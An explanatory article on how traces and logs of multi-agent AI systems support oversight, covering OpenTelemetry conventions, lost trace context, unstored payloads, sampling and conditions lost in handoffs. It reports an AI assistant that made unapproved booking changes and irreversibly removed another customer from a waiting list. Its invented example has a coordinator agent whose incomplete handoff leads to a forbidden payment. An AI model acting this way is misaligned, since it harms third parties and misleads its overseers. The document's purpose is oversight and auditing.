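# Tracing multi-agent AI systems for oversight: what the records show and what they miss

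## Agents, handoffs, traces and what oversight asks of them

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents divide a task and pass work, information and permissions to one another. Tracing means recording each operation the system performs and linking the records so that a reader can follow a task from agent to agent. Engineers developed it to find faults in ordinary distributed software, whose parts run on many machines at once. It now also serves oversight, because the person accountable for what the agents do usually sees their work only through these records.

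### Agents and ways of combining them

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and calling tools until a task is complete. A tool is any function that the surrounding program lets the model use, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* notes that some customers also use "agent" for systems that follow a fixed script, which it calls workflows. A programmer writes the order of a workflow's steps into code, so a reviewer can read the possible paths before anything runs. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so a reviewer can't know its path until the agent has taken it.

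Each agent works from its context, the text and data the model can use when it produces its next output. Agents in the same system often have separate contexts, so what one agent has read reaches another only if something passes it on.

One common way to combine agents is to have a coordinator direct helpers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in use that works this way. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent searches on its own and returns its findings to the lead agent, which decides whether to search further or finish.

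A chain of handoffs has no central agent. Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI*, a developer's account from a company that sells monitoring software, describes a customer-service chain in which a triage agent passes the conversation to a billing agent, which passes it to a disputes specialist.

Agents can also share a memory, which is a file or database that they all read and write. In an example from Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), an agent that reads academic papers notes the name of an important researcher in the shared memory, and an agent that reads industry reports sees the name there and looks into the researcher's company. Neither agent messaged the other, so a record of messages would not include the exchange. Production systems often mix these arrangements.

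### Subtask calls, handoffs and delegation

Suppose a finance manager asks a coordinator agent to settle twenty supplier invoices and authorizes it to pay from the company's account any that are in order. The coordinator sends all twenty to a checking agent, which compares them with the orders and delivery notes. The checking agent reports that nineteen are in order and that invoice 17 is disputed, so the company must not pay it yet. The coordinator then hands the job to a payment agent, which can make bank transfers.

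The coordinator asks for the review through a subtask call, in which it gives another agent a piece of work, keeps control and waits for the result. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the name "agents as tools" for this arrangement, in which the manager agent keeps ownership of the reply.

The step to the payment agent is a handoff because control of the task itself moves to that agent. The coordinator has no later step for comparing the payments with the checking agent's report.

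The manager's permission to pay is a delegation, a grant of authority to act on someone's behalf. A delegation can outlast any single run, and its holder may be able to pass it on. It can also be granted without assigning a particular task. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an owner named Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates, and the grant lapses after the second.

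*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegating a task from splitting it into parts, since delegation also assigns authority and responsibility. Developers' documentation uses the word more loosely. The OpenAI page recommends handoffs "for delegated ownership", while a trace in the Sentry article has an entry named "delegate_research" where a coordinator is plainly making a subtask call. An overseer who finds the word "delegate" in a record therefore cannot conclude that anyone assigned authority or responsibility. In the invoice case, the payment agent certainly received the task, but the handoff alone does not show whether it also received the manager's authority, or with what limits.

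### Logs, spans and traces

A log is a timestamped message that a program emits as it runs. Logs are easy to produce and nearly universal, but OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* points out that they usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from. For example, the line "transfer sent, 14:02:31" in the payment agent's log would not connect the transfer to the manager's request or to the checking agent's report.

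Spans and traces supply the connection. A span is the record of one operation, with its start, its end, some descriptive attributes and the identifier of the parent operation that set it off. A trace is the set of spans that share an identifier and describe one connected run. The span at the top, the root, has no parent. For the invented invoice run, a much shortened trace could look like this:

```
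settle invoices                      (root span)
├─ coordinator: model call
├─ checking agent                    (subtask call)
│   ├─ read invoices 1 to 20
│   └─ model call
├─ coordinator: model call
├─ handoff to payment agent
└─ payment agent
    ├─ pay invoice 1
    ├─ ...
    └─ pay invoice 20
```

The payment agent may well run on a different machine from the coordinator, perhaps in a different company. Its spans can join the same trace only if the request carries the trace context, which contains the identifiers of the trace and the parent span. Without these identifiers, the payments end up in a separate trace with no link to the review. Operators sometimes leave them out deliberately. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* suggests that operators may want to withhold them from external services because internal identifiers can reveal how a company's systems work.

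The vocabulary is that of *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010), which describes a tracing system built at Google. Google built it because a single web search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who saw that a search was slow often could not guess which service was at fault. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives programmers common formats and libraries for such records, uses the same terms today.

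### What changes when a model chooses the next step

Dapper followed software whose steps programmers had written. Agents depart from that in two ways that matter to anyone reading their traces.

One difficulty in reading a trace is that the reader has no expected path to compare it with. Anthropic found that its research agents made different decisions from run to run, even with identical prompts. One might search three sources where another searched ten, and both could be right. Early versions sometimes started fifty subagents for a simple question. A trace records such a run accurately, but normal runs vary so much that an unusual one is weak evidence of a fault.

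A bad result also does not always raise an error. Every span carries a status, and according to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the default value, "Unset", means that the operation completed without an error. It does not show whether the output was good. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, notes that a whole run can likewise finish with a clean status after the agent has called the wrong tool or worked from stale data.

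The Sentry developer ran into a case of this with a system of three agents. An Advocate argued for a technical proposal, a Skeptic argued against it, and a Synthesizer read both briefs and was meant to write a balanced analysis. The analyses kept leaning to one side, although no operation had failed. The Advocate's searches returned three or four solid pieces of data per query, while the Skeptic's search terms matched the available data badly and returned a single generic result. The Synthesizer gave more weight to the better-sourced brief, as a human reader probably would have. The developer found the cause only by clicking through the trace and reading what the tools had returned at each step. This is one person's account of one small system, published by a vendor with a product to sell, so it does not show how often such things happen. But the mechanism is plausible and does not depend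 on anything peculiar to that system.

In the invoice example, suppose the coordinator's message to the payment agent reads "These invoices have been through review, please pay them", with all twenty attached and no mention of the dispute. The payment agent pays all twenty, including the disputed invoice 17. The bank accepts every transfer, and every span ends without an error. People who build these systems are familiar with this kind of information loss. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear in the summaries when helpers share findings through a coordinator, and AAIF's list of failure types includes a sub-agent losing a constraint without the parent noticing.

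The coordinator's message came from an unsupervised handoff decision. An agent chose the recipient, the task and the information to pass on, and no person approved the choice. People usually still have some role. In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer specifies in advance which agents a given agent may hand over to, and the agent chooses among them during the run. The finance manager approved settling the invoices but never saw the sentence that left out the dispute.

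A similar problem occurs in subtask calls, where it has mostly led to wasted work. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system writes the instructions for its subagents, and in early versions these could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent specify an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. When an agent can move money, a vague instruction can have consequences beyond wasted work.

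### What an overseer has to find out

Somebody responsible for the invoice run would want answers to five questions.

1. What happened? Which agents acted, in what order, and what did each of them do?
2. Under whose authority did they act? The manager gave hers to the coordinator, and it was the payment agent that moved the money.
3. Was it allowed? This is a different matter from authority. The payment agent might hold perfectly good authority to pay suppliers and still break the condition on invoice 17.
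4. What caused the bad result? The checking agent reported the dispute, the coordinator dropped it, and the payment agent did not ask about it.
5. Can anyone stop it in time?

A case from August 2026 shows how quickly reversibility can become important. ASD (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the public on cyber security, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted time. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not reverse. Even a perfect record of the run, read the next morning, would have come too late for the other customer. Tomašev and colleagues argue that reversibility should be settled before a task is handed out. They call for tighter limits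 on executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider than on drafting the email.

People consult records for three purposes, debugging, audit and live oversight, and the same trace seldom serves all of them equally well.

Developers debug a system to make it work better next time. They need detail, above all the input and output text of each step, but they can work with gaps in the records. Sigelman and colleagues recorded only a fraction of requests and found that one in thousands was enough for many common uses of the data, which makes sense when a fault recurs throughout the day. In a post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a team that had been running agents in production for months recommends that agents never wait for the tracing system. If that system goes down, the operator loses records but the agents keep running.

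An audit needs the opposite. An auditor has to establish what happened in one particular run and who is accountable for it, perhaps months later. A sample of one in thousands will almost certainly miss the payment of invoice 17, and an outage of the tracing system may cover exactly the minutes in dispute. The record also has to be protected from later editing and include details that a developer can often debug without, such as who granted a permission and which rule applied. For audits, the CNCF team keeps a separate append-only record, to which the system can add entries but in which nobody changes existing ones. It includes every tool call and every governance decision.

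Live oversight means watching a run with the power to interrupt it, so speed matters more than completeness. Dapper's records typically reached the central store in under 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest two per cent could take many hours, according to Sigelman and colleagues. A developer can tolerate that delay, but it is too long for someone trying to halt a bank transfer. Even prompt alerts may come too late. The CNCF team warns that an agent stuck in a tight loop can use up its budget in seconds, before an alert goes out, so the team puts hard limits ahead of alerts. Governments have begun to ask for both records and live oversight. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the guidance calls for auditable decision records and, separately, for a human in or on the loop.

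Live oversight also needs a way to intervene, which a trace does not provide. AAIF recommends circuit breakers, which pause or end a run once it exceeds a limit on cost, number of steps or duration, and loop breakers for agents that repeat themselves. These would catch a runaway agent but not the payment of invoice 17, which takes no more steps and costs no more to process than that of invoice 16. Only a check that covers the dispute and runs before the transfer goes out would stop that payment.

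## What a standard trace records

The coordinator and the payment agent in the invoice example may come from different suppliers. A reader can follow a run through both only if their spans use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry publishes lists of such names, called semantic conventions, and one set covers generative AI. The database company Greptime (2026) dates that set to April 2024, when OpenTelemetry formed a working group on recording calls to language models. The group has since extended its work to agents, tool calls, message content and quality evaluation.

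The conventions specify which operations should have a span and which attributes each span should carry. Instrumentation is the code that creates the spans during a run. It usually comes as a library for a particular agent framework, a toolkit for building agents.

### The status of the conventions

As of October 2026, OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI were not a stable standard. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* gives their status as "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June, and that the repository still had no official release on 21 August. In June, the repository's front page had "TODO" where OpenTelemetry would normally give the published schema's address. *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), part of a Chinese-language series on monitoring agents, still described the conventions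 as in development on 8 October.

In May, CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) declared the OpenTelemetry project as a whole ready for widespread production use, but this did not make every set of conventions within the project stable.

The attribute names are not yet settled, which makes the records harder to search reliably. OpenTelemetry asks the makers of older instrumentation to keep emitting the old names by default and to switch to the newest ones only when a user sets the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. Two agents in the same run can therefore use different names for the same attribute. Fngi warns that after a software update, a dashboard that filters on one name may miss part of the data without any sign of a problem. An empty search result is then poor evidence that nothing happened. Fngi suggests converting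 all names to one version as the data leaves the agents, and regularly checking that the dashboard still includes all the data it should.

### Spans for agents, workflows and tools

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the spans that matter most for a multi-agent run:

- `create_agent` covers the setting up of an agent, usually on a remote service that hosts agents. This may happen weeks before the run under investigation, in which case the span sits in a different trace.
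- `invoke_agent` covers one invocation of an agent, from the request to the result.
- `invoke_workflow` covers a coordinated process that involves several agents. The project had added it by the end of April 2026.
- `execute_tool` covers a single tool call.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* separately defines calls to the model itself, and most of these calls appear under the operation name `chat`.

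Each span also has a kind, which shows where the work took place. A program that calls an agent on a remote service, such as AWS Bedrock Agents, emits an `invoke_agent` span of kind `CLIENT`. When the agent runs inside the calling program, as agents built with LangChain or CrewAI do, the span's kind is `INTERNAL`. OpenTelemetry defines no matching span for the remote service to emit. The `CLIENT` span therefore records the call from the caller's side, showing when the request went out, when the answer came back and whether the call failed. An overseer can see what the remote agent did in between only if that agent's operator also records it and the two sets of spans are linked.

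The conventions assign each attribute one of four requirement levels. Instrumentation must always supply a required attribute, and must supply a conditionally required one when the stated condition holds. It should normally supply a recommended attribute, and supplies an opt-in attribute only if the user turns it on.

For `invoke_agent`, the required attributes are the names of the operation and the model provider. The agent's name, identifier and version are required only when available or applicable. An instrumentation library that doesn't know the agent's name can comply by naming the span `invoke_agent`. From that name, an overseer can learn only that some agent ran. The provider's name is a best guess and may be wrong, because several companies offer their models through the same programming interface as OpenAI's.

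The choice of framework also affects which spans a trace contains. CrewAI has a "crew", a group of agents that is distinct from any of its members, so its instrumentation should emit an `invoke_workflow` span for the group. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) uses special agents to direct the others and reports them as `invoke_agent` spans. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, instrumentation that cannot distinguish a group from a directing agent should not emit workflow spans. Counting `invoke_agent` spans may therefore give a higher number of agents for ADK than for CrewAI, even when the arrangement is much the same.

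Someone also has to write the instrumentation for each framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work, because engineers must find places in the framework to attach the code, map the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

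### How a handoff appears

A handoff has no span type of its own. The published list of operations had nine entries at the end of April 2026, and those not already mentioned cover data retrieval and other kinds of model call.

The record that appears instead depends on the framework. OpenAI's Agents SDK presents each permitted handoff to the model as a tool, with a name such as `transfer_to_payment_agent`, which the model calls to hand over. The SDK's own tracing format has a handoff span that names the sending and receiving agents. A developer who exports these records in OpenTelemetry's terms has to record the handoff as either an `execute_tool` span for the transfer tool or an `invoke_agent` span for the receiving agent. The conventions also permit a custom operation name where no standard one applies. A custom `handoff` operation would keep handoffs distinct from other tool calls and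 agent invocations, but monitoring software built around the standard names may not recognize it.

Subtask calls also appear as `invoke_agent` spans, so an overseer may have to use the order of events to distinguish them from handoffs. After a subtask call, the calling agent usually makes another model call to process the result, whereas after a handoff it does nothing more. This test is reasonable on a complete trace, but a calling agent that crashed, or whose later spans are missing, would look just like one that had handed over. Fngi describes the conventions for recording how several agents work together as still developing, whereas those for a single model call are fairly mature.

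### The invoice run in standard terms

Suppose the coordinator and the checking agent run inside the company's own program and the payment agent runs on a remote service. The invented run could then produce this tree, in which a few model calls are left out:

```
invoke_workflow settle_invoices            INTERNAL
├─ invoke_agent coordinator                INTERNAL
│  ├─ chat model-a
│  ├─ invoke_agent checking                INTERNAL
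│  │  ├─ execute_tool read_invoice         (20 spans)
│  │  └─ chat model-a
│  ├─ chat model-a
│  └─ execute_tool transfer_to_payment_agent
└─ invoke_agent payment                    CLIENT, from the company's program
   └─ invoke_agent payment                 INTERNAL, from the payment service
      ├─ chat model-b
      └─ execute_tool send_payment         (20 spans)
```

The payment agent has two `invoke_agent` spans because each side emitted one. The handoff appears as the call to the transfer tool, followed by the start of the payment agent. The table lists the main fields in these spans.

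| Field | When it is present | What an overseer learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and parent identifiers | Always; the root has no parent | Which operation set off which |
| Start and end times | Always | The order of events, for instance that the check ended before the first payment |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | Whether the step was a model call, a tool call or an agent's run |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required on model calls and agent invocations | Whose model the agent used, as far as the instrumentation could tell |
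| `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | If available or applicable | Which agent acted, and in which version |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | If available | Which model the program asked for |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended on model calls | Which model answered |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | If available | Which other records belong to the same conversation |
| `error.type` | If the operation failed | The kind of failure; absent throughout this run |
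| Token counts | Recommended | How much text a model read and wrote |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in | The text itself, including the checking agent's report |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Opt-in | An agent's standing instructions, and the tools it could have used |

With the opt-in fields switched off, the overseer can see that a checking agent read twenty invoices, that a payment agent then called `send_payment` twenty times, and that nothing failed. The dispute over invoice 17 is missing because it appears only in the text of the report. The invoice numbers may well be missing too, since the arguments of a tool call are part of the payload. Token counts give only a faint hint that the coordinator left out the dispute. If the checking agent wrote 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the coordinator passed on 20,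 the coordinator shortened the report, but a good summary would also be shorter.

No field in the table identifies the person whose authority the payment agent used or the rule that allowed the payment. The standard set has no attributes for either, but an operator can add custom ones.

### When trace context stops at a boundary

The tree above holds together only because the company's program told the payment service which trace it was working in. For requests over the web, programs usually do this with a header called `traceparent`. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, defines its format. For the call to the payment service it could read:

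```
traceparent: 00-7c1e4b0a9d2f4e68b35a1f0c8e7d6b92-3fa2c81d5e907b46-01
```

The hyphens separate four parts. `00` is the version of the format. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, which every span in the run shares. The 16 after that identify the caller's current span, here the `CLIENT` span for the payment agent. The receiver's first span takes this value as its parent. The final `01` means that the caller is recording this trace. The programs around the agents write and read the header, which is normally not part of the models' input.

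If the header fails to arrive, the payment service has no way of knowing that a trace already exists. It makes up a new identifier and starts again from a root of its own:

```
trace 7c1e...
invoke_workflow settle_invoices
├─ invoke_agent coordinator
│  └─ ...
└─ invoke_agent payment                    CLIENT

trace e40b...
invoke_agent payment                       INTERNAL, now a root
├─ chat model-b
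└─ execute_tool send_payment               (20 spans)
```

Both halves look like complete, successful runs, and neither contains a warning that the other exists. An auditor who starts from the company's trace finds a review and a call to a payment agent that returned without an error, while one who starts from the disputed payment finds twenty transfers with no visible origin and may never learn that a review took place.

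The header can disappear because a proxy between the two companies strips out headers it does not recognize, or because a queue stores only the body of a message. Some operators deliberately withhold the header from outsiders.

The direct remedy is for every program that sends work to another agent to pass the header on, and for every program that receives work to read it. Developers can test this by running a known task and checking that its trace has a single root. This takes engineering time at each boundary, and if another company runs the receiving agent, that company has to cooperate.

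A shared conversation identifier is a partial substitute for the missing parent link. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires `gen_ai.conversation.id` on every span of a conversation and uses it to group related traces. If both halves of the invoice run had the same identifier, an auditor could find one from the other, but would still have to work out from the times which step led to the payments. The identifier also has to cross the boundary where the header was lost. It may have a better chance if the developer puts it in the body of the request, along with the task.

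A company can also record its agents' calls at a point they must all pass through. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes such a product, then in public preview. The gateway records each model or tool call that goes through it, even when the program making the call has no instrumentation, and records the identity behind each tool call. This account comes from the seller, but the principle is sound. The drawback is that every agent must route its calls through one more component. A payment service run by another company would probably not do so, and the gateway has no record of calls that bypass it.

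### When payloads are not stored

By default, the conventions leave out the part of the record that an overseer of the invoice run most needs. OpenTelemetry's reason is privacy. Its definitions of the message fields warn that the content is likely to include sensitive information and personal data. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed instrumentation to capture prompts and answers but required that users be able to turn this off. Its first reason was that people may type personal information into these applications.

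In the invoice example, the messages would contain suppliers' bank details, prices, staff names and perhaps the grounds of the dispute. Copying them into a tracing system creates a second store of confidential data, which is often open to every engineer who debugs the software and may be run by an outside vendor.

In OpenTelemetry's Python tools, a single environment variable, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, controls message capture, but someone must set it before the run. An investigator who discovers the wrong payment a week later cannot recover messages that nobody stored, unless the agents' own programs kept them.

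One way to limit the exposure is to keep payloads in a separate store with tighter access. NewReleases' release note *opentelemetry-util-genai 0.1b0* describes a hook in the same Python tools that can upload content to a storage system the operator chooses. Snowflake applies the idea within its own product by letting only people in approved roles open the full text of a request. An engineer could then debug the invoice run from its structure, and an auditor with the right role could read the report on invoice 17. The operator has to run a second system and manage a second retention period. If the payload store deletes its contents after thirty days and the tracing system keeps spans for a year, an auditor in month three will find the payment but not the message that led to it.

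The conventions also let instrumentation offer filters that remove or shorten messages before storage. Filtering out bank account numbers seems sensible, since the overseer rarely needs them. Shortening is riskier, because a filter that keeps the first 500 characters of the checking agent's report could easily save nineteen approvals and cut off the sentence about the dispute. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the checking agent never raised the dispute. A marker at the cut would at least warn the reader that text is missing.

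The case for storing messages in full, under restricted access, seems strong to me for agents that can spend money, but only because no other field records what the messages contain. Even the full text may not be enough to judge a handoff.

### When the operator keeps only a sample

Operators often keep the traces of only some runs, mostly to save money. According to Snowflake, agent traces are longer than those of traditional applications and contain more and larger spans, and some teams already worry that the growing volume will force them to sample or discard data. Snowflake sells storage for such data, so it has an interest in the problem. But a run does produce a lot of text when every model call carries its full message history.

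Suppose the company keeps 5% of its runs, chosen at random, and that three runs in a month paid a disputed invoice. Each faulty run has a 0.95 chance of being discarded. If the choices are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857. The chance of holding at least one is the remainder:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, or about 14%

The chance of keeping all three faulty runs is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. In general, if an operator keeps a share *p* of runs and *n* of them are faulty, the chance of keeping at least one faulty run is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 5% rate, it takes 59 faulty runs to bring that chance to 95%. With only three faulty runs, the company would have to keep about 63% of all runs to reach 95%.

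An auditor who wants the trace of a specific payment has a 5% chance of finding it, no matter how many other runs the company has kept.

Broken trace context makes sampling losses worse. In an unbroken trace, the last part of the `traceparent` header shows the payment service whether the caller is recording, so both sides can keep or discard the run together. Once the trace has split, each side samples independently. If each keeps 5% of traces, the chance of keeping both halves of a given run is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400.

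Selecting which runs to keep can work better than sampling at random, depending on when the selection happens. Many systems decide at the start of a run, which avoids storing unwanted spans, but little information about the run is available then. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available when a span begins so that a sampling rule can use them. For an agent invocation, these are the operation, the provider, the requested model and, for remote calls, the server's address and port. For a workflow span, the only listed attribute is the operation's name. A rule applied this early therefore can't select the runs that will go wrong.

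The alternative is tail sampling, in which the system holds all the spans of a run until it ends and then decides whether to keep them. It can keep every run that failed or took unusually long, but neither rule would save the invoice run, which finished normally and without an error. The company could instead base the rule on consequences, keeping every run that contains a `send_payment` call and sampling the ones that only read documents. It would then have the full record of every payment at a fraction of the cost of storing every run.

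Tail sampling needs enough memory to hold unfinished runs, and an agent's run may last for hours. It also needs all the spans of a trace to reach the same place before the decision to keep or discard it. If the trace has split at the payment service, the rule will keep the half with the transfers but may discard the half with the review, which contains no `send_payment` call. A separate audit log of every tool call, like the one the CNCF team keeps, records the actions regardless of sampling. The log must also store the checking agent's report, or a reference to it, for an auditor to see what the coordinator left out.

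## What passes between agents in a handoff, and why it was made

Suppose the company kept the whole trace of the invoice run, including the text of every message. The coordinator's message to the payment agent is true but incomplete, and an auditor can find what it leaves out only by comparing it with the report the coordinator read just before sending it.

### The four parts of a context handoff

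A context handoff is the transfer of information from one agent's context to another's. It happens when control of a task moves to another agent, when an agent sends out a subtask, and when it receives the result. A handoff has four parts, and information can be lost between each part and the next.

| Part | In the invoice run | Where a trace can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender knew | The checking agent's report, including the instruction not to pay invoice 17 yet | Input to the coordinator's last model call before the handoff |
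| What the sender sent | "These invoices have been through review, please pay them", with all twenty attached | Arguments of the call to the transfer tool |
| What reached the receiver's model | The same message, after the payment service's standing instructions | Input to the payment agent's first model call |
| What the receiver used | Apparently the request to pay and the list of twenty | Nowhere; a reader has to infer it |

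A trace contains the first three parts only if the operators store payloads, and the third also depends on the payment service sharing its records. In this run, the coordinator's message arrived unchanged, but information had already been lost when the coordinator wrote it. The span for that step was also marked successful.

To find the loss, an overseer can list every statement in the input to the coordinator's last model call that limits what may happen next, then look for each one in the input to the payment agent's first model call. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, includes a similar audit. In the system it examines, an orchestrator gathers the requirements and a sub-agent writes the code. The audit covered 292 builds by seven models. It sorted failures by whether the orchestrator never obtained a required detail, obtained it but left it out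 of every call to a sub-agent, or passed it to a sub-agent that still got it wrong. In one build, the orchestrator lost the name of the field that held an uploaded document, `file_data`. The code tried three other names and never found the document. Builds with a handoff loss averaged 0.18 on compliance, against 0.44 for the rest. Some of that gap may exist because orchestrators drop more details on harder tasks.

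A trace can only partly show what the sender knew, because it can hold the text in the model's context but not how the model understood it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, points out that a poor handoff can mean either that the writer never understood something or that it understood but left it out, and that nobody can observe which on real tasks. The difference hardly matters for invoice 17, because the checking agent stated the dispute outright. It would matter if the coordinator had needed to piece the dispute together from several delivery notes.

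Establishing which information the receiver used is even harder. A sentence in a model's input may have no effect on its output, and no standard attribute marks the sentences that did. If the payment agent had received the condition on invoice 17 and paid anyway, the trace would show both facts, but not whether the agent overlooked the condition or decided that it did not apply. An experimenter can learn more by running the receiver many times on otherwise identical input, with and without the sentence, and checking whether its actions change.

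*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) turns a comparison of this kind into a measure. It compares an agent that starts from a summary with one that starts from the sender's full working material. If longer inputs did not themselves make models less reliable, the cost of the handoff would be

*h* = *G*(summary) − *G*(full material)

where *G* is the negative logarithm of the probability of success. For example, if an agent succeeded 60% of the time from the summary and 90% of the time from the full material, *h* would be ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. The complete definition adds a correction for the length of the input, because a long input can cause failures of its own and so hide part of what the summary cost. The measure gives the total effect of a summary on the next piece of work. It does not identify the missing sentence.

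### When a condition survives as a remark

The coordinator could have mentioned the dispute and still caused the wrong payment. Suppose it had written, "All reviewed. There is an open query on 17, which the purchasing team is following up." A search of the payment agent's input for "17" would find the dispute, but a reader could easily read the sentence as background information.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this kind of loss in invented office tasks, such as sharing a document that still lacked a security approval. A reviewer with the full record first identified the obstacle. A second model call then wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action based on that handoff, without seeing the underlying policy. In all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle, so any later failure came from the handoff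 or the executor's response to it.

When the handoff included the obstacle in full, the executor never took a forbidden action. When the handoff described the unresolved approval as a loose duty to check, it weakened or lost the obstacle in 76.7% of episodes, and the executor took a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated compression weakened more of the handoffs (97.2%) but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of episodes. The experimenters chose the framings to make the condition harder to preserve and told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative, so these figures don't estimate how often agents lose a condition in ordinary use.

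A safe result can also hide a bad handoff. Sun and colleagues gave 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, to each of two versions of the executor, which took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the executors were also instructed to check for visible authorization, the figure fell to 1.6% on the same handoffs. A payment agent with such an instruction might well hold back invoice 17 on its own. An overseer who counted only wrong payments would then see no problem, but the same message could still mislead the next agent that relied on it.

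The experimenters also repaired the handoffs by adding four pieces of information from the original record. For invoice 17 these would be:

```
status:          do not pay
until:           the dispute is resolved
who can decide:  the finance manager
meanwhile:       pay the other nineteen
```

With all four in place, the executors recognized the obstacle 99.2% of the time, up from 6.2%, and took no forbidden actions. The explicit stop mattered most, since recognition fell to 40.6% when the repair left it out but stayed above 90% when any one of the other three was missing. Fields like these would also help an overseer, because a program can check whether "do not pay" reached the next agent far more reliably than it can judge a paragraph's tone.

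### Summaries of summaries

In longer chains, each agent may write its summary from the one it received. Liu measured the resulting loss with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. One agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. For comparison, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. A designer had shown that all the rules of each game fit within that limit.

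All six models did worse in the chain. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from keeping its history was lost in the notes. For most of the models, a chain of eight agents did about as well as a single agent did after four rounds.

Further versions of the chain separated the causes. In one, each agent received the complete record of earlier rounds. In another, it received a 300-character note whose writer had been able to read that complete record. On the ten games where the model gpt-6.1-sol lost most, the loss on the five-point scale broke down as follows:

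| Source of the loss | Points |
|---|---|
| Changing from one agent to another | −0.05 |
| Compressing the record once | 0.82 |
| Compressing an earlier note again and again | 1.82 |
| Total | 2.59 |

A new agent given the full record did as well as the agent that had been there throughout. About 70% of the loss came from writing new notes from earlier notes. The share was 82% for gpt-6-astra but 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, which lost about as much from a single compression. Liu therefore recommends keeping the raw record outside the agents' contexts and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. An operator that already stores full traces has much of what this requires.

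Asking the writer to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open made little difference. This is consistent with the success of the four-part repair, which restored correct information from the source, whereas a ledger only rearranges what the writer already has.

The games are artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size occur in real work. The chains also mostly lost rules that no single agent had yet worked out, whereas in the dispute over invoice 17 the checking agent had already written down its conclusion. Facts that a note stated correctly usually survived, and for gpt-6.1-sol they reappeared correctly in the next note 89% of the time. At that rate, about 70% would survive three handoffs if each step were independent (0.89³ ≈ 0.70). An auditor who compares each message only with the one before it may find every step acceptable, so the auditor should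 also compare the last message in a chain with the original report.

### Truncation on the way to the model

Even if the coordinator sends the full report, the payment agent's model could still miss the dispute. The harness, the program around the model, controls what goes into the model's input and may shorten a long text before passing it on.

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examined an agent that diagnoses faults from low-level records of the Linux operating system. In 720 runs, the agent's harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results by dropping everything past a fixed length, although the largest input filled only 5.75% of the space available to the model. Among the shortened results, a field near the start reached the model in 99.3% of calls and a field near the end in 4.7%.

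Missing data did not always produce a wrong answer. In a controlled test on faults that left several clues, the agent identified the cause in 15 of 15 runs with the cuts and 14 of 15 without them. It made up for the lost data by making more tool calls, with the median rising from 53 to 68. On a larger record from a production system, with a fault that left only one good clue, the agent was right in none of five runs with the cuts and three of six without them. Sehgal and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the cuts caused the errors, and they studied only one harness and one model. The condition on invoice 17 resembles the second case, because the payment agent has no other way to learn of the dispute.

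They could measure the loss because their transcripts stored both the full tool result and the text that the model received. Many logs store only one of these. An auditor who has only the shortened text can't tell that anything is missing, while one who has only the full text may conclude that the payment agent knew about the dispute and ignored it. The remedy is to record the text before and after the cut, or at least both lengths. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks and found that two cut tool output by position, regardless of its structure. One of those two kept only the first 500 characters.

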